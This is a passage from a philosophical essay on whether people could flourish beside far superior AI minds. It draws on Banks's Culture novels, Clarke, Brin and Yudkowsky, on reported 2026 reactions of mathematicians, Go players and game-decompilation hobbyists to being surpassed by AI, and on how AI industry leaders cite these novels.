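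Responding to Bostrom, Agatonović (2025) argues that meaning and values in human life are intrinsically tied to work, and that the idea of a solved world overlooks this. This seems too strong as a general claim, since small children and retired people can have very meaningful lives. It is easier to believe a weaker version, that people often find out what they want by trying to do something. A composer may discover that she likes harsh chords while failing to write a sweet tune. If the Hub had written the tune for her, she might never have found out.

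The plumber example also doesn't settle who decides what kind of future there will be. This commenter and Yudkowsky largely agree on that question. Both would let a machine keep people safe but leave people responsible for the largest decisions.

### Who keeps the peace?

The commenter who thought that people need Minds to restrain would-be conquerors could fairly object that a Culture without Minds couldn't be just as safe. Preferring that Culture would be like preferring a city with no police and no crime, which doesn't help anyone decide whether to dismiss the police.

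Yudkowsky replies that the Minds are then a necessary evil. He still treats the loss as real, but he concedes the practical conclusion to his critics. He had already limited his question to which future people would like if both were open to them and there was no particular need for heroic self-sacrifice. His argument is about what to prefer among safe options, and it gives no reason to refuse an option if it is the only safe one.

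But the need for a peacekeeper doesn't justify everything Minds do. A power that stopped wars and coups and otherwise left people alone would satisfy the commenter without having to write symphonies or run the trams.

Another reader asked whether people could do without a superior machine. If everyone became wiser first, even over several generations, they might keep the peace by themselves and then grow at their own pace. Somebody replied that people had been trying to produce reliably good human beings for at least four thousand years, and that a machine that worked could be copied.

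Another reader warned that if careful people set very strict conditions for building a superintelligence, others with lower standards might build one first. This is the most serious practical difficulty for Yudkowsky's preference. If waiting for humanity to grow up means that somebody careless builds the first Mind, most people would sensibly give up their leading role to a kind Mind instead. That would still be a loss, but a much smaller one than they might suffer by waiting.

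### The fastest grower

Yudkowsky wants people to become more intelligent, until they are Minds themselves. A reader called Zubon objected that out of six billion people, at least one will want to do this as fast as possible, and will soon be able to make everyone else's efforts unnecessary. If the guardian allows this, it has only passed the problem on to someone else. If it doesn't, it is restricting one person's intelligence because others aren't ready for anyone that smart, which Zubon called "an odd moral stance".

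Yudkowsky agreed that there was a problem. If the people you compete with can gain power arbitrarily fast, you may have to grow faster than you'd like to keep up. He proposed that a superintelligence could either separate those who grew too fast from everyone else or change the rate at which they experienced time.

The second proposal makes sense only for minds that run on computers, whose speed someone can adjust. Suppose one woman doubles her abilities every ten years of experience, and one man every forty. If the guardian runs her at a quarter of his speed, she will live through ten years while he lives through forty, and both will have doubled once. Growth per calendar year equals growth per year of experience times the number of years experienced in each calendar year, and the guardian would keep that product the same for everybody.

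Readers found this unattractive. One objected that the slowed person doesn't become a Mind any sooner in a way that benefits her, but only misses years of human life she could have had. Another pointed out that people would care a great deal how fast they ran, and that society would split into groups that could hardly talk to each other. To someone running at a quarter of normal speed, a two-hour dinner with friends would seem to last half an hour, and everybody else would seem to be gabbling.

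Separating people by distance looks better, since Yudkowsky has already said that he can accept remote superiors. But the guardian would have to decide who had grown too much and make them leave, perhaps without their families. That would give a great deal of power over people's lives to a guardian that is not supposed to meddle.

The critic who objected to different speeds also proposed creating large numbers of new people who didn't care about status. Everyone now alive could then be exceptional in some community, or be the hero of a simulated adventure among friends designed to be glad they had been deceived. This might well work, but a patron in Brin's novels would be doing the same thing if it bred a client species for gratitude.

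So Zubon is right that growth doesn't end overshadowing, but growth does change its character. If the composer's old classmate has spent fifty years growing and now writes quartets that she can't follow, she may feel envious, but he began where she did and she can grow as he has if she likes. Humanity also keeps its leading role, since the person at the front is one of its own. Yudkowsky's complaint on behalf of the species stands up to this objection better than his complaint on behalf of each person.

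### A guardian with nobody inside

Yudkowsky hoped to avoid creating a rival to humanity by building a superintelligence without conscious experience. Bostrom's book suggests that this alone would achieve little, because it raises a problem that would remain even if the AI felt nothing. *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (Hammerton, 2024) sums up the problem as what we would have left to live for if AI could do better than us at almost anything we might consider doing, including enriching our own lives.

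An unconscious guardian would have to leave most things alone, as Yudkowsky seems to accept, and also stop people from building their own Minds, at least for a time. One of his readers asked whether such a guardian would let anyone create the Culture, and which textbooks it would ban. Karellen also kept humans away from something they weren't ready for, and many readers hold it against him.

Bostrom looks for purposes people would still have if the guardian gave them all the help it could. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes his answers as a series, for people with stricter and stricter ideas about what counts as cheating. People who object only to artificial bliss could spend eternity appreciating art or drinking tea, which stays enjoyable after many thousands of cups. Those who want drama and the chance of failure could play sports or climb Everest without using a helicopter.

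People who want to make a difference to somebody are harder to satisfy. One person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber has someone to save. The first person would agree to this because giving the climber a purpose also makes a difference. Astral Codex Ten calls this gimmicky, but suggests a more natural version, which is playing in the World Cup for a community that really cares about the result. Yudkowsky would dismiss the pledge as an invented role. The World Cup is harder to dismiss because the fans' hopes are real, even though the game is invented.

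According to the review, sport probably wouldn't survive so much knowledge. Suppose a computer could predict exactly how much each person would lift after years of perfect training. Only a few people with ideal genes would compete, and the winner would be whoever followed the training programme most exactly. One of them might lose because he missed a session to attend his mother's funeral. Suits doesn't seem to have a reply, since his definition of a game requires obstacles but not suspense. People could agree not to look at the predictions, but they would have to trust each other.

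Bostrom also mentions zones where the machines would not rescue anyone, so climbing would carry a real risk of death. The review raises the question of what should happen when a climber at the bottom of a crevasse changes her mind and calls for help. Linter's friends in "The State of the Art" faced much the same question when he raised his hand.

For the strictest people, Bostrom suggests ritual. Nobody can send a robot to fast for them on Yom Kippur. If a grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, only they can do it. The same is true of many secular acts. The Hub could draft a better apology than most people, but it couldn't apologise or keep a promise on their behalf.

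Yudkowsky's second step doesn't hold for any of these acts, because their value depends on who performs them. They are already a large part of most people's lives. The woman who writes quartets can play for her brother, settle a quarrel with her daughter and keep her word, however clever the Hub becomes. None of this gives her much say in what the Minds do with the galaxy.

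## Do people give up when something better than them arrives?

Clarke and Yudkowsky both guess at how people would respond to something far more capable than themselves. In Clarke's Golden Age, scientists lose heart because the Overlords have probably made every discovery already, though sport flourishes. Yudkowsky thinks people would feel a loss even if they carried on working. When they wrote, Clarke had no real cases to check his guess against, and Yudkowsky had little besides chess. Since then, programs have overtaken the best human Go players, and in 2026 AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so some people can now describe what being surpassed is like.

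People may work less hard, enjoy the work less, or feel that it no longer matters. These reactions needn't go together. An exhausted nurse may work harder than ever at a job she no longer enjoys but still thinks important.

### Effort

In March 2016 the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol lost four of five games to AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind. According to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol retirement reported worldwide* (2019), he submitted his retirement letter on 19 November 2019, aged 36, after a 24-year career. He told a news agency that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". CNN (2019) reports that he attributed his one win to a probable bug in the program.

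Lee had played on for more than three years after the match, and at 36 he may have had other reasons to stop. The reason he gave also applies mainly to people at the very top, since a professional ranked fiftieth already faced dozens of players he couldn't expect to beat.

The Go professionals who kept playing got better. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They judged each move by using a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the program's own choice. The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs in 2017.

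Players also began to leave familiar sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, novel moves scored on average 0.61 points lower than familiar ones on the researchers' quality index. Afterwards, the difference was only about 0.09 points.

Players seem to have done more than memorise the program's moves. About 60 per cent of their moves differed from its choice, and those improved too. Moves after the twentieth also improved, and by that point almost every game has reached a sequence nobody has played before. Shin and colleagues allowed for differences between players, so the retirement of weaker ones can't easily explain the result. We can't tell from their data how many people gave up Go, or whether those who stayed still enjoyed it.

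Lee also said, in a remark that Shin and colleagues quote, that AlphaGo had made him realise "I must study Go more." So the program gave him a reason to study as well as a reason to stop. Go players could at least learn from its moves, whereas Clarke's scientists were discouraged without getting any such lessons.

Some mathematicians have used AI's discoveries the way the Go players did. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model constructed a non-sofic group, an infinite structure that no finite one can approximate. The result connected two earlier papers by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom, who quickly published a simpler version and built on it, according to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession* (2026).

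Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had more cause to give up. He had spent months on a proof about whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds, and he thought it might define his life. On 8 September OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had settled a major version of the question in 88 hours, as Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* recounts. Buckmaster kept going, and in November he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted their own solution, which *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) lists among the year's events.

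Other mathematicians have changed direction. Jacob Tsimerman announced at the ceremony where he received one of the field's highest honours that he would soon join OpenAI to work on AI safety. He will still be working, but the move takes a leading mathematician away from mathematics.

A few months is too short a time to test Clarke's prediction. People tend to finish what they have started, and a professor with a permanent post has little reason to leave it. If research declines as it did in the Golden Age, it will probably be because fewer young people take it up. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI company, told an audience of about 150 at Berkeley that they might be entering a profession that would no longer exist. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes their response as anger and frustration.

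Research could also decline even if everyone stayed keen to do it. In a comment on Aaronson's August 2026 blog post *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, one reader complained that an AI company had taken a project that would have been ideal training for a student. People learn to do research by solving problems within their reach. If AI solves those problems first, a student who still wants to become a mathematician may lose the chance.

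### Enjoyment

A computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a program on an ordinary phone can now beat anyone. In *Math after AI* (Windows on Theory, 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak writes that chess is "actually thriving". He gives no figures, but people clearly still play, take lessons and watch tournaments. Tournaments forbid players to consult a program during a game, which fits Suits's view that games depend on unnecessary obstacles.

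Unlike chess players, people at work often can't choose when to involve the machine, and the evidence about them is mixed. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 participants in total. Some participants used ChatGPT for one task and then did a different task alone, while others did both without help. The tasks were ordinary office work, such as writing a performance review for a subordinate (Fortune, 2025).

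People did better work with ChatGPT, but the improvement didn't carry over to the task they did alone. When they moved on to it, their interest in the work for its own sake fell by 11 per cent and their boredom rose by 20 per cent. These figures come from the researchers' article in Harvard Business Review, which Low (2025) excerpts.

The researchers suggest that AI takes over the most demanding parts of a task, which are also the most stimulating. This may explain why working with AI is dull, but it explains less clearly why people are bored when they get the demanding parts back. A simpler possibility is that writing an email unaided feels tedious by contrast, just after a machine has written one for you. Participants also felt more in control when they went back to working alone, yet they enjoyed themselves less. The experiments covered short tasks that few people would choose as a hobby,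 so they are weak evidence of how a composer would feel after ten years beside the Hub.

Other research suggests that enjoyment depends on which parts of the work people keep. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, a study of writers, warns that people are less satisfied and produce worse work when they play a passive part in the early, creative stages, and that the better writers may suffer most. By contrast, *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites several reviews and experiments in which AI-assisted teaching raised students' motivation. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* summarizes earlier studies suggesting that employees find work more meaningful when they take part in decisions and remain accountable for the outcome.

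That is encouraging for now, because current AI makes enough mistakes that somebody has to check its work and take responsibility for it, whereas one of Banks's Minds would seldom need checking.

Hobbyists who rebuild video games had a different problem. Volunteers used to spend years working out a game's source code from the finished program. Some wanted to run old games on new machines, find glitches or preserve lost code, while others liked the challenge. The website decomp.dev tracked how much of each game they had completed.

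On 15 October 2026 the administrator of decomp.dev, known as Encounter, announced that the site was closing because AI had broken "the community aspect" of the hobby. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes Encounter as explaining that watching the percentages rise had been a fun way to stay motivated when every fraction took real human effort. Now that anyone could pay for AI to raise them, Encounter said, the site had become "a hollow numbers game". But *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that the site kept tracking existing projects after it stopped accepting new ones and removed its public list. Some other groups "have given up altogether", according to *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (McClure, 2026).

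A volunteer can still rebuild a game by hand, but can no longer tell from the percentages how hard the other volunteers are working. The volunteers were also making something other people wanted, and those people can now get it sooner. That is better for anyone who only hoped to play an old game on a new computer, but people who loved the shared struggle have lost most of what made it shared.

### Being needed

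Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, made nearly the same complaint as Yudkowsky a week after OpenAI's announcement. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he wrote that he expected to prove any future theorems only for enjoyment or edification, his own or other people's, and never again because "I'm actually needed to prove it".

Aaronson evidently expects the enjoyment to survive. In his August post, he described teaching theoretical computer science to 11- and 12-year-olds at a summer camp, mostly with paper, pencils and whiteboards. The children knew that AI could already solve almost all their puzzles better than any human, but they called out answers anyway, and he counted the camp as a highlight of his year. Someone watching him teach would have seen no discouragement, but he was also asking himself whether he would want the answers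 to the great open problems if getting them meant destroying mathematics as a human practice.

Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had a more personal reason to mind. She had been working towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems, for as long as he had known her. On 6 October OpenAI published a proof of it as one of 372 new results. Their nine-year-old son told her that she had been "cooked". In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson writes that she was probably feeling every emotion at once, including some vindication, since she had never doubted that the conjecture was true.

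Moshkovitz was already reading the proof that evening. She told Aaronson that it seemed like the work of someone on psychedelics and that nobody could read it without AI's help. She still thought a more natural proof might exist. She could also imagine a mathematical world that would be "heavenly" for people with creative ideas, where AI could help check and carry out those ideas. Seven weeks later, three researchers published an AI-generated solution to another problem that she had spent about two years on. Aaronson reported this in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), where he called the drinking "just … *thirsty*" rather than sad.

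Mathematicians working on a problem may want to know the answer, to understand why it is true, or to be the person who finds it. A machine can satisfy the first wish as well as a human can. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the fluid-flow problem, told Quanta Magazine he was thrilled that someone had solved it.

Understanding a proof can take longer than finding it. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he had worked with Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of code, which a computer can check but nobody has read through. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) predicts that mathematicians will be satisfied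 only once they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which will probably take years.

In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, argues that mathematicians should put less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on explaining proofs and finding the right ones. This is real work at present, unlike the roles that Yudkowsky thinks a Mind might invent to keep people happy. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard told the Washington Post that the top models explain the easy parts of an argument at length and the hard parts only briefly. A later model might well do better, so the work may not last.

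Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes a passage from a 2014 book in which Jordan Ellenberg compared mathematicians to action heroes outracing a fireball. As computers took over more of their work, mathematicians reclassified that work as computation and moved on to something harder. This strategy works only while there is something harder that people can do and machines can't.

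A mathematician who loses the chance to be first to prove the Riemann hypothesis can't get it back. How much such a loss matters to people seems to depend on what they have already done and what they still hope to do. Matt Baker, an established mathematician, calls AI a fantastic tool "for me personally, at this stage in my career" in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026). David Bessis, who left research more than 15 years ago, told an audience of mathematicians and students in Paris that something huge was over. In *Beyond the theorem economy* (2026), he admits that the news isn't existential for him in the way it was for them. People who write blogs or talk to reporters aren't a representative sample, so their remarks don't show how common each feeling is. But they do show that Yudkowsky didn't invent the sense of loss, and that a person can feel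 it while still enjoying the work.

### Rivals with jobs to take

These mathematicians have reasons to be upset besides being surpassed. A young one may lose a career and an income, whereas nobody in the Culture needs either. Coda Story also reports worries that AI companies have absorbed everyone's work without credit or payment, and might later restrict access to their models or charge too much for it. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI heard about his progress and adopted the same method. OpenAI acknowledges hearing of the work but denies having seen it before its release. Tao warned that even a rumour of progress can now set off a huge effort "to flatten it", which gives people a reason to stop sharing ideas.

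Many of the game rebuilders' troubles also came from other people. According to Koebler, opportunists took volunteers' public, half-finished projects, had AI complete them and contributed almost nothing in return, which a considerate guardian wouldn't do.

So the distress of 2026 may exaggerate what people would feel beside a kind superior. It may also understate that distress, because today's AI surpasses people at only some of what they do. A mathematician who no longer feels needed at work can still feel needed by students and family, and still has things to fix at home. A few days before the Riemann announcement, Moshkovitz told Aaronson that water was leaking somewhere in their house. When he replied that many of the smartest people he knew expected the end of the known world in 12 to 18 months, she said they should still fix the leak.

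## How are these novels used in arguments about AI, and how much can a story prove?

Several heads of the companies behind these results have praised Banks's Culture in public. So have other very rich men in the technology business, which has puzzled journalists because Banks was a socialist and the Culture has no money. People can look forward to life among kind superior minds without asking whether they would grow there, and few of these admirers seem to have asked, judging by their public remarks.

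### What the AI leaders say

Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI lab Google DeepMind, has called the Culture series "the best picture of a post-AGI future", according to *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026), which collects such statements. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at mental work in general.) On a DeepMind podcast in 2020, he said the novels depict how the universe would look once humanity had built AI and was living alongside it.

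In 2025 his hopes sounded more like Clarke. He told Wired, in remarks quoted by Fortune (2025), that if everything goes well there should be an era of "radical abundance, a kind of golden era". A good custodian provides abundance, as the Overlords did. But Fortune also lists "superhumans" among his themes, along with exploring the galaxy, which the Overlords kept humanity from doing, so he seems to want more for people than comfort.

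Elon Musk said in 2018 that he was "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". His family office is called Excession. His rocket company, SpaceX, lands its boosters on floating platforms named *Just Read the Instructions* and *Of Course I Still Love You*, after Culture ships, as Metavert's *Iain Banks* notes. (Boucher and McAvan mistake the platforms for rockets.) These references don't show what he thinks a Mind would do for people. Boucher and McAvan write that he seems to expect a superintelligence to keep humans as pets unless somebody aligns it with human supremacy, though they give no source. If they are right, he fears something close to the Culture and would prefer humans to be in charge.

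Jeff Bezos called Banks a huge personal favourite, and his company Amazon tried to make a television series from Banks's Culture novels. Mark Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for his reading club in 2015. Commentators often link Sam Altman of OpenAI with the Culture too, but the link seems to come mostly from them rather than from Altman.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay about what could go right with AI. It takes its title from the poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace" and closes with *The Player of Games*. Amodei thinks Gurgeh's victory over the emperor shows that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy", even in a game designed by a ruthless society. In his view, they win because basic intuitions about fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy build on one another over a million small decisions, as destructive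 impulses often don't. He argues that nearly everyone agrees children shouldn't die of a preventable disease, and that it is a short step to agreeing this applies to everybody's children. He thinks AI would only get humanity sooner to where it was already heading. Boucher and McAvan misreport his reason, as though he had written that the Culture won by using AI to cut short competition and violence.

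The novel supports him less than he suggests, because the Culture relies heavily on lies and weapons as well as on its values. Contact blackmails and deceives Gurgeh to get him to Azad, and the emperor dies when Contact's drone turns back a shot aimed at Gurgeh.

Amodei takes up something like Yudkowsky's worry in a section on work and meaning. He thinks it is very likely a mistake to believe a task is meaningless just because an AI could do it better. Most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and it doesn't seem to bother them much. He might spend a day trying to cycle faster up a mountain, and he doesn't mind that someone somewhere is much faster. People who want a sense of accomplishment could still spend years on a very difficult project, and he believes meaning comes mostly from relationships anyway.

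Banks said much the same about art in the Culture. He told Roberts that people there create things for enjoyment and don't try to prove how brilliant they are, because at the back of their minds they know that "almost any Mind could do it better".

This is a reasonable answer to the fear of being outclassed, and it resembles the Hub's answer to Ziller, but it doesn't address whether people should ever catch up. Amodei counts growth in "biological and cognitive freedom" among AI's benefits, which might include the freedom to become more intelligent. But some of his guesses about the economy sound more like custody. He expects that AI will in the long run become so capable and cheap that most people may have nothing to contribute. He mentions a possible economy in which AI systems hand out resources to people according to what the systems think it makes sense to reward in them. This resembles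 giving a dog a biscuit for sitting, even though he wants the judgement to derive ultimately from human values. He also warns that every such scheme has many possible problems.

In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei does use the language of growing up. He recalls a scene from the film *Contact* in which an astronomer, asked what one question she would put to aliens, says she would ask how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. Amodei wishes he had their answer, and he calls the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage" that will test humanity as a species. But he wants humanity's social, political and technological systems to mature, and they could do so without any individual becoming more intelligent.

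### Who decides on the exception?

Boucher and McAvan, literary scholars at Deakin University in Australia, think the novels do some harm among AI leaders. They argue that a certain reading of Banks gives powerful people a ready-made and rather prestigious way to justify what they are doing anyway. They don't claim that Banks caused the AI industry or that its leaders are trying to make his plots real.

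On their account, the industry's story about AI has two stages. The first is painful disruption in the near future, and they cite projections that 30 to 40 per cent of white-collar workers could lose their jobs within a decade. The second is superintelligence and plenty for everyone. The Culture provides an attractive picture of this later stage, and Special Circumstances, whose secret agents do terrible things for good ends, provides an excuse for the disruption that comes before it.

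Boucher and McAvan compare Special Circumstances to what the German jurist Carl Schmitt called a state of exception. Schmitt held that the real ruler of a country is whoever can decide that an emergency exists and that the ordinary rules no longer apply. The Culture detests secrecy and elites, yet Special Circumstances is a secret elite that suspends the Culture's principles to protect them. To show this contradiction, Boucher and McAvan quote a passage from *Consider Phlebas* in which Banks wrote that no other part of the Culture more exactly represented what the society stood for, though none embodied less of its everyday character.

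Nick Bostrom once estimated that the future might hold 10^58 digital lives. About 10^10 people will be alive in the middle of this century. If all lives count equally and we add them up, those people make up one part in 10^48 of the total. On those terms, even a tiny improvement in the odds of reaching that future would outweigh any harm to people alive now.

That is a good reason to distrust such sums, but none of the statements about the Culture quoted above depends on one. Amodei's argument is about sick children who are alive today. Boucher and McAvan also move rather quickly between him and Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who wants to replace democracy with a sovereign, although Amodei spends pages on how AI might strengthen democracy and help dissidents against dictators. And they read a lot into the name of Musk's office. In *Excession*, an object from a far superior civilisation appears,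 tests the Minds, finds them wanting and leaves. Boucher and McAvan conclude that Musk sees himself as that superior intellect, manipulating everyone for a goal only he can see, but he may have chosen the name just because he liked the book.

Their account of Contact is also harsher than the novels support. Contact usually tries, however badly, to bring societies forward, but they say it tries to push hostile societies backwards technologically to keep them out of the interstellar community. In February 2026 they wrote that it was absurd to think chatbots were on the threshold of human-level intelligence. A few months later, AI agents settled the fluid-flow problem that Buckmaster had hoped would define his life.

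The novels' question about power is still worth asking despite these mistakes, and it becomes more urgent as machines become more capable. Sma admits to Zakalwe that Special Circumstances can never be sure it is right, and the deaths that followed the Culture's interference on Chel support her point. A company that asks the public to accept harm now for a benefit later is asking for the same kind of trust, but without the centuries of statistics that the Culture can cite.

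*Machina Deus*, a blog post, makes a different complaint about Amodei. It claims that beneath the numbers and footnotes, his essay shows "a deep longing for a submission to gods", and cites his title and his decision to end with the Culture as signs of it. The blogger also asked Anthropic's Claude whom it associated with the words "loving grace" and got Jesus Christ, but that doesn't prove much. But Amodei writes in the same essay that people should have autonomy and responsibility over their own lives.

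### In the leaders' defence

Enjoying novels about a society run by machines doesn't mean a man thinks he ought to run society. People who build AI also benefit from having some picture of success in mind, and fiction offers very few. The science fiction writer Charles Stross complains that technology billionaires have mistaken cautionary tales for a road map. This may be a fair criticism of those who admire cyberpunk, a kind of science fiction about grim cities under corporate rule, but Banks didn't write the Culture as a warning. He thought it was where we might get to after dealing with all our stupidities.

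He also shared some of the industry's hopes. He told Roberts that AI was inevitable, barring catastrophes, and that humanity might stumble into utopia partly by inventing machines "smarter and more decent than we are".

The defence is weakest on ownership. When Roberts asked about critics who saw an American libertarian ideal in the Culture, Banks said he pretty much despised libertarianism of that sort and described his creation as "hippy commies with hyper-weapons". Minds are citizens whom nobody owns, so no shareholder can tell one what to do. Banks said that to become like the Culture, people would have to develop AIs and "let them be themselves", which he called another big ask. A company that sells access to its AI and retrains it when it misbehaves may have good safety reasons for both, but its AI is in a very different position from a Mind. Readers could reasonably ask those who cite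 the Culture as their goal when they plan to give up control, and to whom.

### One ruler or many rivals

Brin dislikes the idea of waiting for a wise machine to take charge. In *Ailien Minds*, published in March 2026, he mocks "giddy optimists" who foresee a golden age of AI-managed abundance and pessimists who expect cold machines to crush people. He thinks the inventors of AI rely on clichés from humanity's wretched past and from bad science fiction. He is equally doubtful about off-switches and about teaching machines ethics, because the machines will find countless counterexamples in their training material.

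Brin would rather use what has already worked. Writing, printing, radio and the internet each suddenly expanded what people could see and know, and he believes that modern societies coped by letting citizens argue with and check one another. In one chapter he calls disputation "our abrasive secret sauce". In "Give Every AI a Soul—or Else", a 2023 essay for Wired, he had argued that AIs should have separate, traceable identities so that they can compete and expose each other's misdeeds. An ordinary person can't outwit a clever lawyer but can hire another one, and Brin hopes people could do something similar with AIs.

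This has a clear advantage over trusting a single guardian. If one ruler is mistaken or malicious, nobody can stop it, and people who are far less intelligent might not even notice the problem, though rivals of similar ability would.

Brin's own novels give some reason to doubt that competition among guardians protects their charges. The patron species of the Five Galaxies are fierce rivals who watch each other constantly, and their institutes have rules for exposing abuse, yet the Pring still have to serve the Pila. Each patron has clients of its own, so none has much reason to question the custom. Competition protects the charges only if some guardians gain by taking their side. Lawyers gain by taking their clients' side because clients can pay or dismiss them, but it is not obvious what people with nothing to sell would offer an AI.

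The Culture also has a great many Minds rather than a single ruler, and they disagree, gossip and sometimes plot. In *Excession*, one group of Minds tricks the Affront, a cruel and warlike species, into a war, and other Minds oppose the scheme. So Banks and Brin differ more over what restrains the machines than over how many there are. Banks relies on the Minds' good character and their fear of being given a rude nickname, while Brin relies on opponents who benefit from catching a culprit.

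Brin also differs from the company heads in treating people as the guardians for now. He calls AIs our heirs and thinks we should learn how to handle them from the way we raise our children. Parents usually hope their children will surpass them, but don't usually expect the children to keep them as passengers afterwards. Brin's table of contents also includes a chapter on augmenting human beings.

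### The trouble with fictional evidence

In his October 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky says that more than half the time when he brought up advanced AI, people replied, "Oh, you mean like the *Terminator* movies". He objects that people argue about AI as if films had already settled the matter, though he doesn't claim that they believe the films.

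A storyteller has different needs from a forecaster. Yudkowsky borrows an example from Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly went extinct, without warning and with nothing to replace it. Such an ending might be far more likely than a heroic victory over robots, but it would be no fun to watch. A storyteller also can't express uncertainty. Yudkowsky imagines a hero who boards an alien ship carrying a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent. A novelist has to choose one weapon and settle a hundred other details, which readers then treat as one package called "the Culture" or "*The Matrix*".

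He puts the problem in terms of bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of possibilities. A story detailed enough to need 100 bits is one of 2^100 possibilities, or about a million trillion trillion. Ninety-eight bits would narrow these to four, and two more would identify the right one. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to find the few possibilities that deserve attention. Someone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped that search and is considering a possibility that a scriptwriter chose.

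Yudkowsky once caught himself arguing about a fictional character as if he were real. Somebody had cited Tunç Blumenthal, from a Vernor Vinge novel, as a sign that linking brains to computers wouldn't make people much cleverer. Yudkowsky answered indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then wondered what he was saying, because Tunç isn't crippled, he writes, "he's unreal".

The same warning applies to much of what people say about kind guardians. Clarke invented the stagnation under the Overlords and Banks invented the Minds' thousands of years of kindness, so neither is evidence for or against a proposal for a protective AI. Amodei is open to the same criticism when he writes that Gurgeh's victory shows which values win, since Gurgeh won because Banks wanted him to. This weakens Amodei's argument only slightly, because he then gives reasons that don't depend on the novel.

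Only fourteen months later, Yudkowsky himself drew on fiction in *Amputation of Destiny*, which is about Narnia and the Culture. He was asking readers which of two imagined lives they would prefer, not using Banks to predict what superintelligences will do. People can learn something about their preferences from a life that nobody has lived.

### Can a novel be an experiment?

Philosophers often argue from imaginary cases, usually described in a paragraph. They ask whether you would divert a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five, or plug yourself into a machine that gave you perfect experiences. De Smedt and De Cruz (2015), in *The epistemic value of speculative fiction*, argue that novels can work better than these short thought experiments. Both rely on our ordinary ability to imagine the future and to ask what would have happened if something had been different, but a novel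 adds detail and draws the reader in emotionally.

De Smedt and De Cruz compare the trolley problem with an episode of the TV series *Battlestar Galactica*. Robots called Cylons are hunting the last human survivors, whose leaders suspect that a passenger ship is giving away the fleet's position. The leaders destroy the ship, with 1,345 people who may still be on board, and the other 47,973 survive. A viewer who would readily pull the trolley switch may find this much harder to accept, even though the ratio of lives saved to lives lost is higher. De Smedt and De Cruz think that brief cases leave out the context people need to judge them, and that experiencing the fuller case is part of understanding it. A novelist also has to fill in the dull parts of an imagined future, whereas research they cite shows that people thinking about the distant future tend to imagine only its main features and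 overestimate how good or bad it would be.

Borstner and Todorović (2025), in *Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details*, disagree with the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who argued that thought experiments resemble laboratory experiments and that novels are just longer thought experiments. They object that a laboratory experiment works because it excludes everything except the factor under study, whereas a novel includes charming characters, symbols, subplots and emotional language.

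People's judgments about even short thought experiments are worryingly easy to sway. Their view of sacrificing a life changes with the victim's nationality, and how harshly they judge it depends on whether they can identify the victim. The order in which they read the cases also affects their judgments, even if they are professional philosophers. Borstner and Todorović reason that if a few stray details can sway readers in a paragraph, four hundred pages of them must sway readers far more. They allow that a philosopher may take a case out of a novel, simplify it and test it separately, as one might with Ursula Le Guin's story about a planet with sixteen women to every man. But they remain pessimistic about using thought experiments to explain what fiction can teach.

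De Smedt and De Cruz themselves mention an experiment that should worry their side. People read stories containing facts that the researchers had made up, and some of them afterwards claimed to have known those facts already. Readers apparently absorb a story's claims about the world without remembering where they came from, which is close to what Yudkowsky feared.

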